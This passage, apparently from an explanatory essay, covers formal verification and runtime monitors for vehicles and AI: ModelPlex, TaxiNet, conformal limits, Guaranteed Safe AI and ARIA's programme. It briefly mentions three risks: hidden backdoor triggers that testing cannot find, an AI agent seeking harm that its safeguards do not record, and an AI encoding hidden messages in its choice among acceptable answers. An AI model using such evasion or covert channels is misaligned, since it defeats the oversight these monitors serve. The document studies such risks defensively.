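The cart's computer cannot try every value of b, so a theorem prover eliminates b in advance. The equation for the speed gives b = (v − v⁺)/T. Putting this into the equation for the position leaves a test that uses only measured values:

2T ≤ v − v⁺ ≤ 3T and x⁺ − x = T(v + v⁺)/2

If T is half a second, the cart must lose between 1 and 1.5 m/s in each step. On the wet floor it slows only from 4 to 3.5 m/s, so the monitor raises an alarm after the first step. The prover, KeYmaera X, also proves that the test follows from the model, so the engineer does not have to guess what to monitor. A monitor that checked only whether the cart had hit the wall would raise its alarm too late to prevent the crash.

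An invariant links the test to safety. It is a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every step the model allows. For the cart it is v² ≤ 4d, where v is the speed, d is the distance left and 4 is twice the weakest braking rate. If the invariant holds before a step and the step passes the test, it also holds afterwards. So as long as every step passes, the cart can still stop in time.

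When a step fails, a fallback controller takes over. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) prove in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* that each of its commands must be one the verified controller could have given in the same situation. For the cart, full braking always qualifies. If untrusted software commands the cart to accelerate towards a wall that is too close, the monitor can reject the command before it reaches the motor. The fallback then brakes, and the guarantee still holds.

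The guarantee is weaker if the fault is in the floor, because the monitor can detect it only through its effects. For this case, Mitsch and Platzer prove that the system would have stayed safe if the fallback had taken over at the start of the bad step and the motion had followed the model from then on. Neither condition holds on the wet floor, and as the first section showed, the warning comes too late for a cart that starts braking four metres from the wall at 4 m/s. The engineer has to leave a larger margin from the start or provide a fallback that does not depend on the same assumption, such as an anchor that works on a wet floor.

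The monitor is itself a program, so it adds to the trusted computing base. The tool VeriPhy can produce verified machine code for such monitors. The same line of research also produced a verified checker for the proofs that KeYmaera X exports, according to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*.

### Imprecise sensors and slow drift

The test above requires exact measurements, so readings from real sensors would constantly fail it. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) assume that each measurement is within a known distance Δ of the true value. A step passes if some pair of possible true values, each within Δ of its measurement, fits the model. The condition on the controller is stricter, because its commands must be safe for every possible true value within Δ of the measurement.

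They call this the assumption of "non-faulty sensors" and suggest combining several sensors to detect faults and correct outliers. The racing car's scanner violated this assumption, because a reflected ray can turn a reading of 2 metres into the maximum of 5. The car moves at most 24 centimetres between readings, so a monitor could flag such a jump. But a reading also jumps when a ray passes the end of a wall and enters the next hallway. A monitor that relies on the same scanner may fail to distinguish these two kinds of jump at corners, where a false gap is most dangerous.

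Slow changes are harder to detect than sudden ones. Suppose an aircraft measures another aircraft's speed, which the model treats as constant, with an error of at most Δ = 0.1. Two measurements of the same speed can then differ by up to 0.2. A monitor that compares each reading only with the previous one will accept 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75, even though the first and last differ by 0.25. By Mitsch and Platzer's formula, the unnoticed deviation over n steps can reach 2Δ(n + 1), or 2.2 after ten steps.

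They therefore designed a monitor that keeps a running range for the true value. The reading of 0.5 puts the speed between 0.4 and 0.6, and the reading of 0.6 narrows this to between 0.5 and 0.6. The reading of 0.75 would require a speed of at least 0.65, which is above that range, so the monitor raises an alarm. Checks of this kind still do not catch a constant error, such as a sensor that always reports 0.8 when the speed is 0.5.

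In simulations with perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With imprecise sensors, a water tank's monitor should have raised an alarm on about 6% of the steps it accepted, while a train controller's monitor made no such errors.

### TaxiNet and the weakest assumption

TaxiNet is an experimental neural network that helps guide an aircraft along a taxiway. It uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. Păsăreanu and colleagues wanted to guarantee that the aircraft stays within 8 metres of the centre line and never turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

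They did not choose an error limit in advance. Instead, they calculated the weakest assumption about the network's outputs that would keep the aircraft safe. Let M be the controller and the aircraft together, P the safety property, and N any combination of camera and network. A is the weakest assumption if, for every N,

M combined with N satisfies P ⇔ N satisfies A

where ⇔ means "exactly when". A stronger assumption would also keep the aircraft on the taxiway, but it would rule out some networks that are safe.

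To calculate A, the researchers divided the aircraft's position into left, centre and right and its heading into left, straight and right, which gives nine states. They first checked that the aircraft is safe if every estimate is correct. Then they allowed any estimates, right or wrong, and worked backwards from each failure to find the sequences of estimates that lead to it. The weakest assumption excludes exactly those sequences.

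For example, an aircraft that is on the right and pointing right must turn left immediately. Three of the nine possible estimates make the controller do this: "right, pointing right", "right, straight" and "centre, pointing right". The network can therefore be wrong about the position by several metres, or about the heading, without endangering the aircraft. It must not output "centre, straight", because the controller would then steer straight ahead. Developers can test a network against such conditions using labelled images, and the conditions are easier to meet than a requirement that every estimate be correct.

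During operation nobody knows the aircraft's true state, so the researchers also derived a version of the assumption that refers only to the estimates. A monitor can check this version because the model aircraft starts in a known state and responds predictably to each command. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead, and an estimate makes the controller turn right. In the model, the aircraft is now right of the centre line and pointing right. If the next estimate does not produce a left turn, the monitor stops the aircraft.

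The monitor thus calculates the aircraft's position from the commands, as a navigator without landmarks does from course and speed. This assumes that the aircraft moves as the model predicts. If a gust of wind or a slippery surface pushes the real aircraft sideways, the calculated position will be wrong, and the monitor may accept an estimate that takes the aircraft off the taxiway.

### How often the monitor would stop the aircraft

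To find out how restrictive the monitor is, Păsăreanu and colleagues ran the network on 11,108 images and recorded how often it gave each estimate in each state. They put these frequencies into PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities over all possible runs of a model. They confirmed that the modeled aircraft never violates either safety limit when it has the monitor. They also found that the probability of a stop approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for the more accurate of two versions of the network.

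The published frequencies for one version help to explain this. When the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, the network gives the correct position 96% of the time but the correct heading only 67.5% of the time. As a result, the controller wrongly turns right in about 29% of cases. After that turn, the aircraft needs to turn left, but there is about a 26% chance that the next estimate won't make it do so. Including the smaller risk from wrong left turns, the monitor has about an 8% chance of stopping the aircraft at its second decision.

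Many of these stops would probably be false alarms on a real taxiway, although none are in the model, where each one prevents the aircraft from leaving the taxiway or turning too far. The model treats all positions from 2.7 to 8 metres right of the centre line as a single state, "right", and an aircraft in that state that keeps heading right fails at the next step. A real aircraft 3 metres from the line would still have 5 metres to spare. The PRISM result gives the chance of a stop, so it does not measure what share of stops are false alarms.

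Finer divisions would make the model more realistic, and they seem practical to compute. With 101 position bands instead of three, the assumption grew from 7 states to 301 and took 82 seconds to compute. Frequent stops could make operators distrust the monitor, as too many advisories would with ACAS X. Stopping also has to be safe, which is plausible for an aircraft on the ground but not for one in the air.

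### Error limits from past data

Where a proof needs a number for the largest error, engineers can use conformal prediction, a statistical method that requires no model of the camera or the network. Suppose they test a network on 99 images with known positions and put its errors in order of size, and the 95th smallest is 0.8 metres. If the next image comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The chance that it is at most 0.8 metres is therefore at least 95%. In general, for n images and an accepted failure rate α, the limit is the kth smallest error, where

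k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

This guarantee covers one new image. If a vehicle makes 100 estimates on a journey, the error in any of them could exceed the limit. By the union bound, engineers who want a 95% guarantee for the whole journey need α = 0.0005 for each estimate. That takes at least 1,999 test images, and with exactly 1,999 the limit is the largest error among them.

The guarantee is also an average over all situations. TaxiNet's position estimates were correct 96% of the time on the centre line, 60% on the right and 32% on the left. If most test images came from the centre, an overall limit could hold for 95% of images and still fail regularly near the edges, where the aircraft has least room. One remedy is to calculate separate limits for different states. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) cites recent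 work on such limits and recommends writing them into an explicit contract between the perception network and the software that uses its output. The paper is a research agenda and does not test the idea.

A runtime monitor cannot check whether a perception error is within the limit the proof assumes unless it has another source for the true value. A second sensor can be that source, but it may fail in the same fog or darkness as the camera.

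### Combining monitors into one probability

Most proofs rest on several assumptions, and each may have its own monitor. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) combines the monitors' outputs into one estimate of the probability that the guarantee holds.

Each monitor produces a confidence between 0 and 1 that its assumption is true. The monitor is calibrated if its confidence matches how often the assumption is true. For example, the assumption should be true 80% of the time when the confidence is 0.8. Engineers can correct a poorly calibrated monitor by fitting a curve that relates its past outputs to how often the assumption turned out to be true.

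If the guarantee needs two assumptions and the monitors' confidences are 0.9 and 0.8, the simplest way to combine them is to multiply them, which gives 0.72. This is the exact probability that both assumptions hold if the monitors are perfectly calibrated and the assumptions are independent. Without independence, the true probability could be anywhere between 0.7 and 0.8. The range can be much wider at lower confidences. For two confidences of 0.5, the product is 0.25, but the true probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5.

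Ruchkin and colleagues consider it a cautious simplification to treat two assumptions as independent, unless the same cause can violate both. When both assumptions must be true, however, a common cause makes the product of their confidences too low, so the estimate is still cautious. If two assumptions with confidence 0.5 always fail together, both are true half the time, but the product is only 0.25. Assuming independence is dangerous for backups, because they can fail together, as in Butler and Finelli's example of three programs that vote.

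A good estimate that the assumptions are true is not automatically a good estimate of safety, because a system can be safe even when they are false. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore use two further quantities. Let e₁ be the largest chance that behaviour outside the model is nevertheless safe, and e₂ the largest chance that behaviour within the model is safe although the assumptions exclude it. If the combined confidence is wrong about the assumptions by e₃ on average, they prove that it is wrong about safety by at most

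e₁ + e₂ + e₃

An engineer who only wants to avoid overstating safety can ignore e₁ and e₂, because if the assumptions guarantee safety, safety is at least as probable as the assumptions.

The method was tested on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and must stay between 10 and 50 metres from it. In each run the vehicle approached the pipe and had to turn sharply, and in about a third of runs a stuck fin limited the turn. One monitor estimated whether the vehicle's position and heading were within the region the proof covered. It tracked many possible states of the vehicle, gave more weight to those that fitted the measurements, and reported the share of the weight inside the region. The other monitor checked whether the last four observations fitted the model of motion.

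The second test was the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The car counted as safe if it reached the top within 110 steps. In some runs the hill was steeper than the proof assumed.

In the table, "ranking" is the chance that a randomly chosen safe moment gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so guessing would score 50%. "Error" is the average gap between the confidence and the actual frequency of safe outcomes, in percentage points.

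| Monitor | Underwater vehicle: ranking | Underwater vehicle: error | Mountain car: ranking | Mountain car: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State is within the proof | 80% | 11.1 | 70% | 28.5 |
| Motion fits the model | 66% | 23.9 | 67% | 24.1 |
| Product of the two | 82% | 10.7 | 78% | 12.9 |
| Curve fitted to both | 83% | 7.9 | 76% | 12.9 |

Combining the monitors clearly helped with the mountain car. For the underwater vehicle, multiplying their outputs was barely better than using the position monitor alone, and the difference in error was well within the variation between repeated trials. The fitted curve did somewhat better there, but fitting it requires recordings of both monitors together. Engineers can develop the monitors separately if they multiply the outputs instead.

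An average can hide dangerous overconfidence. The researchers sorted the confidences into ten ranges and found that, in the worst range, the product overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points in both tests. Squaring the product removed the overstatement for the underwater vehicle, on average, but more than doubled the average error. It hardly helped with the mountain car, where the overconfidence was in the range above 90%, because squaring lowers 0.95 only to about 0.90. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using the combined confidence as an early warning, not as the final judgment on safety.

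### When conditions change

The proofs did not cover the stuck fin or the steeper hill, and the monitors detected many of the failures these changes caused. But the researchers calibrated the monitors on a random half of their data and tested them on the other half, so both halves had about the same mix of normal and abnormal runs. The results do not show how the monitors would perform with a different mix or a new kind of fault.

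A change in the share of unsafe moments can change what an alarm means, even if the monitor's error rates stay the same. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm in 90% of unsafe moments and 10% of safe ones. If a third of all moments are unsafe, an alarm means an 82% chance of danger. If only 1% are unsafe, the same alarm means an 8% chance. An engineer who calibrated the monitor in the first setting would overestimate the danger in the second, and the reverse move would lead to an underestimate.

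Conformal limits have a similar weakness, because they are guaranteed only if new images come from the same source as the test images. Li and colleagues gave this condition, the absence of distribution shift, as their example of a proper assumption. If the engineers collected their images in daylight, the limit of 0.8 metres is not guaranteed for driving at night. A monitor can compare new images with the test images, but it needs enough new images to distinguish a real change from chance, and the vehicle keeps moving while the monitor collects them.

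Zheng and colleagues recommend that a perception component report "unknown" or a degraded status when its assumptions fail or its uncertainty becomes too large. A verified safe controller could then take over, as in ModelPlex. But reporting "unknown" requires some sign that the assumptions have failed. The racing car's scanner gave no such sign when it lost a reflected ray, because it returned the same reading as for an open hallway. Zheng and colleagues also list combining different kinds of evidence among the open research problems, along with the accuracy of the simplified descriptions that proofs rely on.

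## Guaranteed Safe AI: proofs that need a model of the world

The racing car's proof needed a model of one hallway, and TaxiNet's needed a model of one taxiway. A general AI system could affect its users, a hospital's supplies or a country's power grid, so a proof that its actions are safe would need a model of whichever of these it could affect. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers build such world models and prove advanced AI systems safe relative to them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence, partly because somebody could hide a trigger for bad behaviour in an AI system so well that testers have no practical way to find it. Nobody has yet carried out their research agenda for a general AI system.

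### World model, specification and verifier

The framework has three components. The world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier uses the world model to check whether the system, or a particular output, meets the specification. If the verifier checks each output before it takes effect, the AI system can remain a black box.

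In the formal version, the world model m takes a state s and an action a and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. If r is the highest acceptable probability of harm, an action passes when

p(harm) ≤ r for every p in m(s, a)

The set represents ignorance that no single probability can express. Suppose an AI system that controls a power grid is about to switch off a line for repairs. In the model, the chance of a blackout is 0.1% in normal weather and 0.4% in a heatwave, but the model includes no probability for a heatwave. The action passes if r is 0.5% and fails if r is 0.3%, however unlikely a heatwave is.

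Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. For world models they list six levels:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the assumptions about the world are hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned collection of causal models, tested by whether it gives enough weight to models that people have written |
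| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |

Level 5 suits specifications that mention only a program's inputs and outputs. For example, lean-zip's round-trip theorem does not depend on who compresses a file or why. Harm is an effect on the world, so a specification about harm usually needs a model of the world.

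The scale for specifications runs from 0 to 7. Level 0 has no specification, level 1 relies on human judges, and level 2 uses rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets. Level 3 uses hand-written rules for a few limited properties, level 4 uses logical formulas in which neural networks define some of the concepts, and level 5 uses specifications that AI assembles from human-audited parts. Level 6 uses hand-written specifications of comprehensive safety properties, and level 7 is a complete description of everything people might want in any situation.

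The verifier's scale runs from 0 to 10. Levels 1 to 5 are kinds of testing, from improvised tests to fuzzing that looks at the system's internal states. At levels 6 and 7, the verifier would cover every possible input if it ran forever, and at level 8 it also measures how much it has covered so far. Level 9 gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 gives one with a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough.

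Guaranteed Safe AI also requires the world model to include all future effects that matter to the specification. A proof therefore assumes that the model omits nothing relevant that the system can influence, and no verifier can check that assumption.

### Building and validating the model

Engineers can write a world model by hand where they know or control the surroundings, as they do for aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that handwritten models would be enough for human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems, so they expect AI to do much of the modelling.

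A language model could write the world model as a probabilistic program, which makes random choices and can calculate how likely each outcome is. A program for an epidemic might randomly choose how many contacts each person has and which of those contacts lead to infection. An epidemiologist could read the program and object to the contact rate. But a readable program can still predict badly, which Dalrymple and colleagues see as a main difficulty.

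Developers could also learn the model from data. Learned models are often confident and wrong in new situations, so the proposal is to keep many candidate models and weight each by how well it explains the data. The exact weights are usually too hard to calculate, but neural networks and sampling methods can approximate them. The approximation should improve with more computation, though extra computation does not help if the candidates don't include the right model.

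The most ambitious option is to prove that a model is a sound abstraction of physics, meaning that it never rules out anything the physical laws allow. A sound model can specify that the temperature stays below 50 degrees without giving its exact value. Producing and checking such models would take an immense amount of computation. Developers can combine rigorous models of sensors with weaker models of social effects.

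Each approach is validated differently. The test at level 2 would catch a collection of models that gives almost no weight to the standard account of how a disease spreads, but it would miss a mistake that all the published accounts share. At level 3, the experts read the model itself. They can object to a wrong number, but a missing effect is harder to notice, as the WPA2 proofs showed.

To model people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing possible behaviours without predicting which one will occur. Suppose a delivery robot needs three seconds to cross a footpath, and its model limits pedestrians only to a speed of 2 m/s, in any direction. A pedestrian can cover 6 metres in that time, so the robot may cross if nobody is within 6 metres. This is a conservative over-approximation because it allows for more than people actually do, but a jogger at 4 m/s would still exceed the speed limit.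 A limit of 10 m/s would cover almost everyone, but the robot would have to wait until nobody was within 30 metres, and on a busy street it might never cross.

### Errors that accumulate and a safe fallback

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for an imperfect model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, and the AI system provably meets its specification for n steps in the model, then it meets the specification in reality with probability at least

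(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The limit on ε has to hold at every step, whatever happened earlier, and the formula does not provide a way to find ε. By the 3/p rule, engineers would need about 3,000 representative steps without an error to support a value of 0.001. But the steps may not stay representative because, as the paper notes, a powerful AI system is likely to create situations nobody has seen before.

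They therefore suggest approving the system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode. As in ModelPlex, a runtime monitor would also hand control to a trustworthy backup when observations contradict the model. In one such design, the verifier only has to check, a few steps ahead, that the backup could still rescue the system, rather than prove that the main controller is safe indefinitely. This resembles the "safeable" advice of ACAS X, and it fails in the same way if the rescue does not work as the model predicts.

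### Screening orders for DNA

One of the eight applications that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA and other biological molecules. The specification is to reject sequences that people could use to make pathogens or toxins, and to accept useful ones. The world model relates molecular structure to disease. An order goes ahead only if its calculated risk is below a conservative limit. A guarantee about the real laboratory would need at least these assumptions:

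| Assumption | Possible check |
|---|---|
| The model never underestimates the risk of a sequence | Tests on known pathogens and toxins, but not on ones that nobody has seen |
| The model includes every route to harm, such as infection, poisoning and changes to a cell's own DNA | Expert review only |
| Customers cannot combine harmless products into a dangerous one | Trial orders, though a supplier cannot see what customers buy elsewhere |
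| The machine makes exactly the sequence that the screener approved | Laboratory analysis of samples |
| Nobody can bypass or alter the screener | Attacks by red teams, and proofs like those for seL4 |
| Society accepts the limit on risk | Public debate and review |

The engineering assumptions in the table are the easiest to test. If the screener catches all of 300 known dangerous sequences, then by the 3/p rule its failure rate is below about 1%, but only for sequences like those. A monitor would help less here than in a vehicle, because a supplier that finds a mistake after delivery may be unable to get the material back.

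A narrower specification removes most of the biology from the proof. A biosafety board could approve a list of sequences, and the machine would make only those. The proof would then concern text comparison and tamper-resistant hardware. The board would still have to be right about every sequence it approved, and researchers who needed a new one would have to wait for approval.

Some supporters suggest a middle course for viruses. The screener would compare every protein that the virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and refuse the order if any pair might let the virus enter a cell. Scientists could test predictions about individual pairs in a laboratory, which is much easier than testing a prediction about a whole human body. But the screener would also refuse useful gene therapies, and it would raise many false alarms. If a virus has 10 proteins and cells have 5,000,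 the screener makes 50,000 comparisons. If one comparison in 1,000 gives a false alarm, a harmless order would trigger about 50. The method also doesn't cover toxins or DNA that enters cells in some other way.

### Bounding harm over many theories

A safety system could base its decision on a pessimistic theory chosen from all those that the data have not ruled out, instead of validating one world model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves limits on the probability of harm for such a system.

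Each theory τ starts with a prior probability P(τ). After the system has seen data D, Bayes' rule gives the theory's new, or posterior, probability:

P(τ | D) ∝ P(τ) × P(D | τ)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose three theories remain, and they disagree about an action the AI system wants to take:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm if the theory is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
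| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| B | 9% | 20% | 1.8% |
| C | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |

The average chance of harm is the sum of the products, about 2.8%. It would be far too low if B or C were true. Taking the worst theory would give 90%, and almost any action looks terrible under some far-fetched theory. Bengio and colleagues instead pick the theory with the largest product, here B. Let τ* be the true theory, τ̃ the one with the largest product, and x the action and its circumstances. After enough observations,

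P(harm | x, τ*) ≤ P(harm | x, τ̃)

The system would therefore treat the chance of harm as at most 20% and reject the action if that was too high.

The theorem requires the true theory to be among those considered, with a prior probability above zero. The theories must all differ from one another and be countable, meaning that they could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The observations must be independent draws from the same source. The theorem also doesn't specify how many observations are enough. If C is true, the figure of 20% is wrong, and the theorem guarantees only that such errors eventually stop.

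The wait can be long when harms are rare. Suppose one theory says that accidents happen in 1% of trials, another says 2%, and the system starts with even odds between them. If the 1% theory is correct, the system needs about 1,500 trials, on average, before the odds reach 100 to 1 in favour of that theory. For accident rates of one and two in a million, it needs about 15 million trials.

An AI system that learns while it acts does not receive independent observations, since its actions affect what it sees next. For this case Bengio and colleagues prove limits that hold with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ. The main idea fits in a few lines. Let R be the probability of the data averaged over all theories, weighted by their priors, divided by their probability under the true theory. If the true theory generates the data, R starts at 1 and its expected value never rises,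 so the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Bayes' rule also makes the true theory's posterior equal to its prior divided by R. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(τ* | D) ≥ δ × P(τ*)

at all times. The system can discard every theory below this threshold and take the worst of the rest. If A, B and C each started with a prior of one third and δ is 5%, the threshold is about 1.7%. The system discards C, and the limit on harm is 20%. If the user wants 99% confidence, the threshold falls to about 0.3%, C stays in, and the limit rises to 90%. With a million equally likely theories at the start and δ = 5%, the threshold is one in 20 million. A single alarming theory that the data have not firmly refuted could then block an action.

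All of this depends on the true theory being on the list. If it isn't, and the observations are independent, the posterior concentrates on the theories whose predictions come closest to the truth on average. A theory can come closest because it predicts everyday events well, yet be badly wrong about a rare disaster. Engineers can check how well the best theory fits the data, but a good fit does not show that the true theory is on the list.

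The method requires data about which outcomes are harmful, but not a written definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues leave producing this data to future work. They also note that an AI agent might seek out situations where harm occurs but its safeguards don't record it.

### Missing models and missing data

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model for the dangers that matter most. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell of two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can affect it for years. Even a perfect model would need data about the starting state of whatever it simulates. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would take up 1.4 billion terabytes,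 and it would show the brain at only one moment.

Misinformation may be even harder to handle, because a user can post a chatbot's answer anywhere and the developer doesn't know whose mind to model. It is also unclear what the specification should forbid, since even a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. Existing uses of formal methods are also much narrower than the proposal. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

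Supporters reply that the model in a safety proof must be true but need not be complete. For example, the delivery robot's model can correctly rule out a pedestrian running at 20 m/s without describing her brain. Supporters also point to a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that trained in simulation. The contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber was the hardest thing to simulate, but an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat many people. This shows that a simple model can be useful, but nobody had proved a limit on the approximation's error, so it could not have supported a safety guarantee.

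The reply works where the harm depends on something with a simple physical limit. A pedestrian can move only so fast, and a power line can safely carry only so much current. No comparable limit is known for the effects of an unfamiliar virus, so the supporters' better answer there is the list of approved sequences.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system could pose a serious danger only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would mean that accurate world models are possible. This argument underestimates how much more a safety proof requires. The proof has to cover every plan that could do harm, whereas the AI system needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way.

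### "Moved it around a bit"

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software on random inputs, makes a more general objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He says that proving an AI system safe relative to a world model doesn't remove the problem ("you've just moved it around a bit"), because the developer then has to show that the model matches reality. He thinks that proving a DNA sequence harmless to humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because so much of human biology is still unexplained. He would prefer researchers to work on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

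He also considers large neural networks far too big for verification tools and says that treating their arithmetic as exact makes the conclusions irrelevant. Szász and colleagues demonstrated the second problem on small networks. These objections are weaker against a verifier that checks outputs. A grid controller's network may have billions of parameters, but the verifier needs to examine only the switching plan the network proposes.

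Dalrymple and colleagues answer the main objection by pointing out that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit so that a regulator can challenge them.

Both sides are right about different cases. Replacing one problem with another is worthwhile if the new one is easier to check. The seL4 developers replaced the question of whether 10,000 lines of code were correct with seven assumptions that reviewers can work through one by one. A developer who replaces "is this sequence harmful?" with "is this model of human disease correct?" gains very little. Hatfield-Dodds accepts formal verification as one part of a portfolio and objects mainly to exaggerated claims for it.

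In a later written comment, Hatfield-Dodds objects that supporters choose narrow, well-understood tasks when they discuss whether the approach is feasible, but refer to the dangers of general AI when they explain why it is important. This objection is hard to answer, and it matters most for systems that talk to people. He also calls runtime monitoring an excellent idea but thinks it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That complaint is mistaken, because a monitor checks some of the assumptions the guarantee depends on.

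### The problem of human psychology

Supporters hope that the framework will help with AI systems capable of manipulating their users. A commenter asked how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or a specification that forbids an AI system from exploiting it. The method used for the robot does not carry over, because psychology has no equivalent of a top running speed. If the model allows every possible response to a message, almost every message will have some harmful response, and the verifier will reject nearly all of them. If the model excludes some responses, somebody has to show that no message could produce them.

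Supporters largely concede this for conversation and do not consider the approach promising for chatbots. They would use it for tasks such as managing supply chains, where the AI system doesn't need to talk to anyone. Even there, the system could hide a message in its choice among acceptable answers. If 1,024 delivery schedules all meet the specification, the choice of one can carry ten bits of information, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The proposed remedy is to prove that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A weaker version limits the number of acceptable answers.

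This removes the need for a model of psychology by restricting what the AI system may do. The commenter also asked how much economically valuable work the system could still do. Many useful tasks, such as writing a report or advising a patient, have no single correct answer and require ordinary language.

### How ARIA's programme changed

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could control valuable physical systems under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. The programme had separate strands for tools, machine learning and applications.

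ARIA cancelled the main part of the machine-learning strand in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he expected ordinary commercial models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon, which made a dedicated team less valuable. The agency moved £18 million to the tools. It later cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main application. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 paper with Dalrymple, succeeded him, and he became an adviser.

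The revised plan of May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, also gives a political reason. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. A gatekeeper cannot protect people from an AI system that can be used without it. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, says that progress in AI had refuted the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk models openly available.

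ARIA is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Much of the environment in such projects is software and chips, which engineers can describe far more precisely than people or ecosystems. ARIA says it changed focus because the threat is urgent, but the change also avoids the hardest part of the original proposal.

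The programme still works on world models, and its tools are meant to represent both known probabilities and cases where the probabilities are unknown, as in the heatwave example. They should also help people find hidden assumptions and compare observations with the model during operation. For subjects such as climate and epidemics, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim at consistency rather than correctness. This is a much weaker goal, because a consistent model can still be false.

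The most concrete work ARIA describes in a physical domain is on the supply of medicines. A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models of its processes. The team is working with companies to test its ideas, but ARIA does not report any system in use whose safety depends on a validated world model. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

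### What a validated world model would have to show

Many AI developers now use "world model" for a neural network that learns to predict how its surroundings will change. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate prediction is not enough to show that such a model is safe. For example, a model that always predicts that no child will run into the road is right nearly every second, but it fails to predict every case in which a child does.

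Zou (2026) explains in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that safety engineers need to know what would happen if conditions changed, which past correlations may not show. Suppose drivers halve their speed in fog, so their accident rate stays the same as in clear weather. A model trained only on weather and accident data will predict that fog adds no risk. An automated car that relies on this model and doesn't slow down in fog could crash far more often than predicted.

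Zou therefore wants world models to state their assumptions, uncertainties, causal links and operating limits explicitly, so that a vehicle can work out how poor visibility affects its safety. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes a format that combines logical constraints, probabilities and causal links, and that people can read and computers can check. Such a format lets reviewers see a model's assumptions about fog, but engineers still need evidence that those assumptions are true.

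Learned models might also come with a measured error. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes AI agents that learn a predictive model and build a simpler, formally checkable one alongside it. It cites earlier work in which researchers measured the error of such simplifications. The measured error could serve as the ε in Dalrymple and colleagues' formula, as long as the agent stayed in conditions similar to those of the measurement.

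Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* (2026) addresses how errors spread. If developers train, test and certify several systems in the same faulty simulation, all of them may inherit the fault, and none of the tests will reveal it. The article therefore calls for whoever deploys a system to validate the learned environment for the particular use before relying on it. For example, a simulated street that is good enough for a video game may not be accurate enough for certifying a car's brakes.

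It also lists questions that the deployer should be able to answer, including where the model stops being reliable, whether anyone has independently tested how the system performs in real conditions, and who can stop the deployment if the evidence proves inadequate. A company that used a model of disease to screen DNA orders could name who can stop the deployment, but would find it much harder to say where the model stops being reliable, because it could not safely test the most dangerous sequences on people.

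## AI debate: a theorem that rests on assumptions about judges and training

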